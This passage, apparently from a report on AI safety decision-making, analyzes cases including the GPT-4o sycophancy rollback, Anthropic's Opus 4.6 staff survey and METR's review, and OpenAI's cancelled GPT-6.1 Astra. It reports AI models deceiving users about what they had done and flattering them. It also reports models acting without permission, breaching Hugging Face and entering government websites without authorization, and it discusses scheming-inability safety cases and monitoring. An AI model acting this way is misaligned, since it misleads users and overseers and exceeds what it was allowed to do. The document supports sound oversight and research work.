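Testing many outcomes creates the opposite danger of false alarms. An auditor who checks both fluency and confidence against promotions, speaking slots and authorship is running six tests. If there were no real links and the tests were independent, each using a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. The auditor should choose one main comparison before seeing the data and treat the others as leads to investigate.

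### Options for a small team

Several developers could give an outside auditor comparable records without showing them to one another. With 40 relevant employees at each of five companies, the auditor could detect a correlation of about 0.2 if it was similar in all five. The auditor should analyze each company separately before combining the results, because differences between companies could otherwise create a correlation that exists within none of them. A single developer could pool records from several teams or years, but repeated records of the same person wouldn't be independent.

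A team of 12 can learn more from an experiment on how its reviewers read. Each reviewer could judge ten short memos, five polished and five plain, each about a different invented model. The auditor would write both versions of every memo with the same findings and probabilities, then randomly choose which version each reviewer saw. This would produce 120 verdicts and let the auditor compare each reviewer's judgments of polished memos with their judgments of plain ones. Half the memos would argue that the model is dangerous and half that it is safe, to test whether polish helps warnings as much as reassurances.

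Such an experiment tests whether these reviewers give fluent accounts too much weight, but it can't show whom the company promotes. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know someone is studying them. To find out what they do under the pressure of a real launch, an auditor would have to follow actual safety judgments from first draft to final decision.

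## Tracing how particular safety judgments were reached

AI developers have published enough about a few of their safety judgments for outsiders to trace them from the test results to the release. The method has five steps:

1. List the findings that staff had on the day of the decision, leaving out anything they learned later.
2. Find out who had doubts, including people whose doubts were vague or outside their own job.
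3. See in what form each doubt reached the people who decided. It may have been a score, a written objection, a remark in a meeting or nothing at all.
4. Compare the published verdict with the findings, and note what it omits or states too firmly.
5. Check what happened afterwards, to the model and to the judgment.

How a doubt was presented is usually the best clue to why the developer accepted or rejected it. If fluency decided the matter, the doubt and the reassurance should have had similar evidence behind them, and the developer should have accepted whichever was explained better. If measurement decided it, the outcome depended on whether anyone had quantified the doubt. One sign of haste is a check that staff knew they needed but skipped. Commercial interest is the most likely explanation when the developer made the more profitable choice regardless of the evidence.

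Companies write most of these accounts themselves after the decision, and they rarely publish what people said in the meeting where it was made. Outsiders can therefore often see that a doubt was dropped, but not who talked the others out of it.

### GPT-4o: a vague doubt against good numbers

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

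OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives enough detail to reconstruct the decision. Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

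The doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

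This outcome didn't require a persuasive memo. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions. Like the engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, the testers had noticed something real but couldn't quantify it.

The A/B test numbers were also less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to judge whether a new version is an improvement. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well when raters grade it, so the favorable test result partly reflected what the model had been trained to do.

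A more fluent tester might have prevented the launch by supporting the feeling that the update was slightly off with ten conversations in which the model praised a terrible plan. An executive could have read them in five minutes. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out fine. If that happened before most launches, it was reasonable to ignore the feeling, even though doing so was a mistake this time.

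Commercial interest is harder to rule out, since a version that users like is also good for business. Still, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its account gives no sign of a deadline. The company had expected the change to be fairly subtle and hadn't planned to announce it, which may have made everyone less cautious.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions.

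### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research well enough to need stricter protections, which its rules then called AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). The model had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote in the system card, as quoted in LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026), that they "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out ASL-4. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

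The best description of the survey comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and saw the questions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

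Five of the 16 first chose an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought less of the model's abilities. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

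Each later account then conveyed less of the doubt. The system card mentioned the five initial answers and the follow-up. Anthropic's risk report for the same month stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR considered this inaccurate and proposed saying that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction.

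Even 16 clean answers would have been weak evidence, because someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. The result would have been the same if every respondent thought the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

Following up with only one side can also shift the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people change their answer when a colleague questions it, whichever answer they gave. Questioning only the five would reduce their number to four on average. Questioning all 16 would also lead about two of the other 11 to switch the other way, leaving about six people who said the risk was higher. But chance alone is a poor explanation for what happened at Anthropic. At that rate, at least four of five people would change their answers less than 1% of the time, so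 the people who switched at Anthropic had probably either misread the question or felt some pressure. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people. ASL-4 was in the title, and staff read in the opening sentence that their answers were a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor problems and the coarse answers as a significant one.

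METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well. It had earlier run randomized trials of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity, and it was skeptical that people's survey answers about those effects are well calibrated. Anthropic's own figures somewhat support this doubt. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Different kinds of work may explain some of that spread, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

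In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic went ahead on the basis of an employee survey when its usual methods could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. He still thought releasing the model with the existing protections was probably right, and that other developers' systems were worse.

The doubt did lead Anthropic to write a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though it had just concluded that the model hadn't reached the research threshold at which its rules called for one. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates that report to February 10, at least four days after the card itself became public. Outsiders could therefore read the argument only after the release, which suggests some haste, though executives may have had a draft earlier.

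### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first report of this kind was a pilot on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

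METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, because Anthropic revised the text in between. METR's copy included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR scrutinized the report far more closely than the Nimrod's independent adviser scrutinized that aircraft's safety case.

METR's review of the section on automated research is the clearest case of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low, but wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report was "inadequate to establish this". METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five main claims it assessed.

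The survey was only part of the trouble. Anthropic had argued that because the model couldn't fully automate AI research, the risk from automated research in general was low. METR saw two gaps in this:

- A model could speed up AI progress dramatically without full automation, for instance by running and analyzing every experiment while people chose the direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, but gave no explicit argument that dangerous automation would appear there later.

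METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was substantially automating a dangerous field. Based on Anthropic's original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. In terms of the earlier example of two memos, the claim was probably accurate but the case for it was weak. A company that checks only whether its conclusions turn out right would miss this fault, and an equally weak case might lead it to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

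METR started its review on March 6 and published the results on May 8, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out, so its criticism could change the wording of a report but couldn't delay the release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, so a harsher review might never have appeared. Anthropic didn't use that power or remove any text, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

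Anthropic's next report came in August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approved that it covered both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. But he complained that the company several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but hadn't.

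An investigator could test Mowshowitz's main complaint by listing every objection that the August report concedes and asking what changed as a result. A concession can make a document sound candid, and so more persuasive, without affecting the verdict. Leaving the verdict unchanged can also be reasonable if the objection is true but minor. Mowshowitz is an articulate critic with views of his own, so his account needs the same check as Anthropic's.

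In November 2026, as Help Net Security reported, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". Earlier reports had used "very low", but the ratings aren't directly comparable because they cover different models and somewhat different dangers. Anthropic could also have meant one chance in 50 or one in 5,000 by "low", so nobody can ever score the rating for calibration.

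### GPT-6.1 Astra: an unwelcome finding wins

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects:

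- It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
- It pushed ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The AP called the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release to concentrate on safer and more capable successors. The Journal's description fits what followed, since OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, 50 days after the announcement.

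OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that the first Astra model had Critical cyber abilities, and that it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

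OpenAI then disclosed on August 18 that it had also paused some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the breach of Hugging Face by one of its models and to early evidence about Astra. Some of the training resumed after two weeks. OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the big run on August 28. It paused training of its latest models again in late September, according to Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization.

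Unlike NASA's managers, OpenAI put the burden of proof on safety in August, taking precautions because it couldn't rule out a danger. In February, Anthropic's tests also couldn't rule out a danger, but the company looked for another way to rule it out and found the survey.

Testers with doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 could point to test results that were worse than the previous model's, whereas those with doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 had to argue that a feeling should outweigh a favorable score. OpenAI had also changed its process to take such doubts into account. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to let deception block a launch. By the time of the first Astra release, it also required models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as people intend, before staff could use them internally.

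It is less clear whether the decision went against OpenAI's commercial interests. The company had reasons to want a release. In August Yicai, a Chinese financial outlet, relayed reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. But another incident would have hurt the business too. Caution was also good public relations at the time, since OpenAI made its announcement the day before its president was due at a White House meeting of AI executives.

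Some online commenters quoted by Yicai were more suspicious of the August pause, and thought "paused for safety" might be marketing or might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work needed, which is some evidence against pure marketing. The Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than earlier models is evidence that its training run hadn't gone badly, although that information presumably came from OpenAI.

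To settle this, an investigator would need to see when OpenAI wrote down the bar and how far below it the model fell. If staff set the bar before the tests, the case would be strong evidence that findings can overrule a launch plan. If executives set it after seeing the results, they could have decided differently at a quieter time. GPT-6.2 Astra's test scores on the same two problems would also show whether OpenAI fixed them or just applied a lower bar.

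One cancellation isn't enough to tell how often unwelcome findings change decisions. The public hears about a model that a company holds back, but may never hear about a poor result that staff explained away before a release.

### Wei Dai on problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai's essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, gives a general account of which doubts delay a release. Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to explain or in a common blind spot. He treats legibility as a matter of degree and uses two categories for simplicity.

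He argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see that a serious problem remains unsolved. They may well deploy it while an illegible problem remains, because the AI looks ready to them. Solving a legible problem therefore removes one obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to work on the problems leaders can't see. He concludes that, for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, work on legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible could be almost as good as solving it.

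The two OpenAI launch decisions fit the first half of this well. Sycophancy was illegible in April 2025, when people could sense it but had no test for it, and OpenAI released the update. By September 2026, OpenAI had a score for deception, and it held a model back. A problem can also move from illegible to legible, as sycophancy did once hundreds of millions of people had encountered it.

In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth broadly shared the worry, but his main concern was that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. He was less concerned that it would make leaders overconfident. His main example was training models on human feedback, which can teach a model to look good to the people rating it. The GPT-4o update is a small case of this, because a signal meant to make the model more helpful probably made it more flattering.

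The premise that leaders won't deploy with a visible problem is open to doubt. OpenAI released the first Astra model while stating that its behavior had become harder to monitor, so executives went ahead despite a problem they understood and had put in writing. It is also uncertain how long an unsolved legible problem delays development. In 2026 the delay was two weeks for some of OpenAI's training, a few weeks more for the largest run, and 50 days between a cancelled model and its successor. If delays are usually that short, solving a legible problem takes little of the time available for the others.

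Legible work can also help with hidden problems. OpenAI used its summer pause to extend monitoring and tighten the isolation of its training systems, and these measures might catch kinds of misbehavior nobody had listed. Wei Dai could answer that monitors find only what somebody thought to look for, and that the philosophical problems he worries about, such as whether an AI reasons well about values, won't set off an alarm.

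His argument also complicates the worry about fluency. If some real dangers go unnoticed because nobody can explain them to an executive, a developer needs people who explain things well, and rewarding them might improve its safety judgments. But the same skill can make an unreal danger legible or make a real one look solved. Legibility depends on what the audience can grasp and fluency on how the account is told, and neither guarantees that the claim is true.

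Testing Wei Dai's claim would require a list of problems that staff knew about but couldn't get across, and the outcome of each. Such problems leave few records, so the GPT-4o testers are an especially useful example. Their case may not be typical, though, because the problem became obvious within three days of launch.

### Which explanation fits each case

Measurement explains most of these outcomes better than fluency does. However, the comparison is biased toward measurement because companies publish test scores far more readily than records of who persuaded whom.

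| Decision | Form the doubt took | Best explanation | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' feeling that something was off | Measurement: favorable numbers outweighed an unmeasured doubt | Pleasing users was also good for business |
| Anthropic places Opus 4.6 below the research threshold, February 2026 | Five of 16 survey answers | Measurement: a coarse survey replaced tests that no longer worked | Haste may explain why the survey was so small and crude |
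| Anthropic's risk report states that no survey participant thought the threshold was met | One respondent who never directly answered | Fluency: a tidy sentence replaced a messy result | The system card had mentioned the initial disagreement |
| Anthropic keeps its conclusions in the August 2026 risk report | Objections that the company conceded in the text, according to Mowshowitz | Unclear: fluency and commercial interest are both possible | The objections may have been too small to matter |
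| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | A real breach, and tests that couldn't rule out Critical abilities | Measurement, reinforced by the breach | Skeptics suspected marketing or a poor training run |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse test results than the previous model's | Measurement: an unfavorable result had a formal route to the decision | Public scrutiny made caution commercially useful |

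## Writing risk judgments so that doubt survives

Anthropic's risk report left out the doubts in its staff survey that the system card had included. A single sentence could have preserved them. Omissions like this are probably among the easiest to prevent, because a developer can change how its staff write judgments without first changing whom it promotes.

### Estimating before anyone speaks

A team that discusses a case before estimating the risk tends to share the errors of its most persuasive member. Suppose eight reviewers are equally good at estimating. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates cuts the error variance to an eighth of one person's. If an opening speech leaves their errors correlated at 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 56% (0.5 + 0.5/8), slightly worse than the 50% that two independent reviewers would reach.

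Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this problem. Experts answer privately in several rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers, and two in which they were less accurate. They also counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, and one in which they were less accurate.

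The IDEA protocol is a shorter version with two rounds:

1. **Investigate.** A facilitator writes questions with numerical answers. Each expert studies the evidence alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows all the estimates without names and asks people at both extremes for their reasons. The group clears up different readings of the question, but nobody has to agree.
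3. **Estimate.** Everyone privately gives a second answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers with a mean or median.

The facilitator also converts the ranges to a common level of confidence. For example, a reviewer might expect 10 reports of bypassed safeguards in a month and be 50% sure that the number will fall between 5 and 20. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from 10 to each end by 80/50, which gives 2 to 26. Reviewers often reconsider how much they know when they see the wider range.

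*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on predictions about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the future density of a destructive starfish. Fifty-eight people in eight random groups completed both rounds, and the answers to 13 questions later became known. The median individual's error score fell from 0.042 before discussion to 0.035 after it, while the median error score for the group averages fell from 0.032 to 0.027. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

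Averaging people's answers helped more than discussion did. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so the later gain might have come only from taking a second look. Still, the method worked by e-mail, and combining the answers of all 58 people did no better than combining those of five to nine.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, which may reflect who works in the field. The men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's, which were somewhat wider. A developer that lets only its most reputed experts estimate a risk may be leaving out some of its best judges. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, although a person's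 confidence in one judgment relative to their others may be informative.

Reef forecasts are very different from judgments about AI risk. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports a closer case, in which IDEA groups accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Like safety reviewers, the groups had to judge whether written evidence supported a conclusion.

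Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on AI. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware without a language model. The experts then estimated the group's chance with a model, given the hardest benchmark task the model could solve. For a model that could solve the most difficult tasks, their estimates came to between 40% and 65%. The pilot was small, and only seven experts answered every question. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded two experts' answers after learning that those two had misread the question.

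Under IDEA, all 16 people in Anthropic's survey would have discussed what the question meant, not just the five whose answers implied more risk. They would then have answered again in private, with a number.

The full protocol takes weeks or months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse (2025)* needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single ransomware scenario. *Scalable Delphi (2026)* examines language models as substitutes for the experts. That would be much faster, but copies of one model probably share many errors, and a developer's own model might be assessing a closely related model.

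A developer can limit the effort by using IDEA only for the two or three claims on which a decision depends. Reviewers should make their first estimates from the test results before they see a draft risk report, because the draft would expose them to someone else's argument before they have formed their own view.

### How likely, and how good is the evidence?

In 1951, Sherman Kent, a founder of modern US intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" to warn of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

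The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to a CIA article. Today ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, gives a percentage range for each phrase. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, did the same for the scientists who assess climate research for governments. The two scales differ:

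| Phrase | US intelligence | Climate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest category | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A security specialist from an intelligence agency and a former climate scientist could both approve the words "very unlikely" when the first means 15% and the second means 3%. Writing the number next to the phrase avoids this.

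Neither scale is fine enough for catastrophes. The lowest climate category includes both the NASA engineers' estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle and the managers' estimate, which was a thousand times lower. For very rare harms, a developer could state the risk to within a power of ten, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year".

Anthropic's published risk judgments have the same problem. It rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

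Both standards also ask authors to judge the strength of the evidence separately from the likelihood. Climate authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement among experts as low, medium or high. The separation matters because two risks of 10% can call for different decisions. Another week of testing will hardly change an estimate from a large laboratory study, but it might move a guess to 2% or 40%. A short delay could therefore be well worthwhile when the estimate is a guess.

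US intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior readers found the combination confusing. An executive who reads "We have high confidence that misuse is unlikely" can easily conclude that misuse is almost impossible, though under ICD 203 the sentence might mean a 40% chance, backed by good evidence. Putting the likelihood and the confidence level in separate sentences makes the distinction harder to miss.

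Teams writing the climate reports had rules of this kind but combined the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how. A developer adopting such rules would need worked examples and an editor who returns drafts that don't follow them.

### Saying what would overturn the conclusion

Engineers who write safety cases use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. Listing defeaters gives reviewers something specific to look for and makes the author think about how the conclusion could be wrong. ICD 203 similarly requires analysts, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change their judgments if detected.

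In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months checking this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)*. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, including some of the reasons it might fail.

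They then found two counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change without hiding it, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

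The reviewers also pointed out that the safety case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google DeepMind was working to improve. They wanted the company to say what observed behavior would invalidate the case. Without such a statement, people can keep relying on an old safety case after it no longer applies to the model.

Leaving an assumption out of a risk report can do as much damage as leaving out an objection. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the company's February risk report had not considered those platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".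 If the February report had listed "the filters run on all traffic" as an assumption, with the name of someone who had checked it, Anthropic might have found the gap sooner.

A long list of doubts can hide the one that is serious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases (2025)* therefore treats the order in which to resolve defeaters, the doubts that could undermine a safety case, as a separate problem. A workable entry states the doubt, what observation would confirm it, who is watching for that observation, and what the company would do if it occurred.

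*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that over-polished safety cases can be coherent because their writers left out whatever didn't fit, a flaw it calls pathological coherence. Reviewers can look for it by asking whether the writers excluded awkward facts, smoothed over expert dissent, or admitted doubts in one chapter and ignored them in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so it applies to alarming accounts as well as reassuring ones.

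### Attaching a dissent record

A dissent record is a written statement of disagreement sent with a safety judgment to the people who decide. Anthropic came close to this when it published the conclusion of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) alongside two reviews, one by the researchers' colleagues and one by METR.

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows why a record is useful. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but added that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Readers learned how divided the company was from a review by Claude, which had been given access to internal messages and wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", as The Next Web reports. Readers would have learned much more from a one-page statement by the senior people on each side, including whether they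 disagreed about the facts or about how much caution the facts required.

A useful record of dissent includes the claim the dissenter disputes, the probability they would give instead, their reasons, and what evidence would change their mind. The main author can reply to the dissent but can't edit it. Every summary, however short, should mention the dissent, because the Columbia engineers' doubts were included in a 40-minute briefing but left out of a three-minute one.

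The form also needs room for people who can't yet explain what bothers them. OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and a box for probabilities wouldn't have helped them. Barrett and colleagues suggest treating unease as a reason for a directed search. If the unease remains afterward, it becomes a formal objection. If it doesn't, the author records how it was resolved. Whether staff dare to write any of this down depends on what happens to people who do, and a form can't change that.

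### An overconfident paragraph, rewritten

Suppose a developer is about to release an invented model called Marlin, and the draft risk report includes this paragraph:

> Marlin does not pose a meaningful cyber risk. Our layered safeguards proved robust under extensive testing, and the team is confident that the model is safe to release.

After following the steps above, the author might write:

> We estimate a 45% chance that an outsider will publicly demonstrate a way past Marlin's cyber filters within 30 days of release. This is the median of six private estimates ranging from 20% to 80%. The evidence is limited. Our staff spent 320 hours trying to get past the filters and failed, but they did not use another AI model to search for weak points, as outsiders probably will. We would raise our estimate above 80% if an automated search succeeded within a day, and lower it below 20% if outside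 testers failed after 1,000 hours. We have run neither test. We also have no good estimate of how much Marlin would help an attacker who got through. One reviewer estimates 80% because our last model's filters held for only nine days, and her statement follows.

The second version is more cautious, and it also shows an executive which two tests would narrow the estimate. It raises the question of how much harm a bypass would do, which the first version hid. It doesn't claim that Marlin is safe to release, because that depends on how much risk the company will accept.

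The phrase "extensive testing" made the evidence sound stronger than it was. When testers find no failures in *n* hours, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. For 320 hours of testing without a bypass, that upper limit is about one bypass every 107 hours. At that rate, outsiders who spent 1,000 hours on Marlin in its first month would find about nine.

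An alarmist draft would need the same treatment. The 320 hours of failed attempts don't support "Anyone will be able to strip Marlin's filters in an afternoon" any more than they support "robust," and its author would have to revise it into much the same paragraph.

The new version is about five times as long, and a whole report written this way would be unreadable, so authors should save such paragraphs for the claims that matter most. Including a number probably won't make readers respect them less, since listeners in the advice experiments didn't think less of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities.

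### Scoring claims after the fact

Numbers also let a developer check later how good its judgments were. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Another is the logarithmic score, the average natural logarithm of the probability the author gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, so authors get their best expected score by writing what they believe. If an author believes that a failure has probability *p* but writes *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A company can undermine this incentive by promoting only the top scorer, because authors can then improve their chance of winning by writing more extreme probabilities than they believe.

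In this example, 50 safety claims each describe a failure as unlikely, and 5 of the claims prove wrong. The table compares authors who each used a single probability for all 50 failures.

| Probability given to each failure | Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0998 | −0.692 |
| 2% | 0.0964 | −0.409 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | −0.693 |

The author who wrote 2% was right 45 times, with a squared error of 0.02² = 0.0004 each time, and wrong five times, with a squared error of 0.98² = 0.9604 each time. The total is 4.82, and dividing by 50 gives 0.0964. On the log score, the same author gets ln(0.98) = −0.020 for each success and ln(0.02) = −3.912 for each failure, for an average of −0.409.

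The author who wrote 10% does better on both measures, but the Brier scores differ by only 0.0064. Since a tenth of the claims failed, an author who gives every claim the same probability scores at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Writing 2% instead of 10% adds only (0.02 − 0.10)², which is tiny because the small gap is squared. The Brier penalty for a single mistake is also never more than 1, so the score barely separates an author who wrote 2% from one who wrote 0.1%.

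The log score has no such limit. Each failure lowers the 2% author's score by 1.61 more than the 10% author's, and anyone who wrote 0% scores minus infinity after a single failure. This suits safety work, where the difference between 2% and 0.1% can decide whether a company adds a safeguard. But one surprise can then dominate years of results. On the log score, the wildly overconfident author in the table scores almost the same as one who wrote 50% every time. It makes sense to report both measures.

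The author who estimated 2% can also beat the author who estimated 10% by luck. If the true failure rate is 10% and the claims are independent, the chance of this over 50 claims is about 11% on either score.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. Over 100 models, there is about a 90% chance that nothing happens. In that case, an author who wrote 1 in 100,000 each time would outscore one who correctly wrote 1 in 1,000, and the company would reward the less accurate author. Very alarming forecasts are easier to test. If someone gave each model a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten uneventful releases would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high.

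Developers can instead score forecasts that resolve within months. Besides the bypass of a safeguard within 30 days of release, staff could forecast:
- whether an outside tester will report, within 90 days, an ability that the system card ruled out
- whether a second team repeating a test will get a result on the same side of the threshold
- whether the company will change a published conclusion within six months

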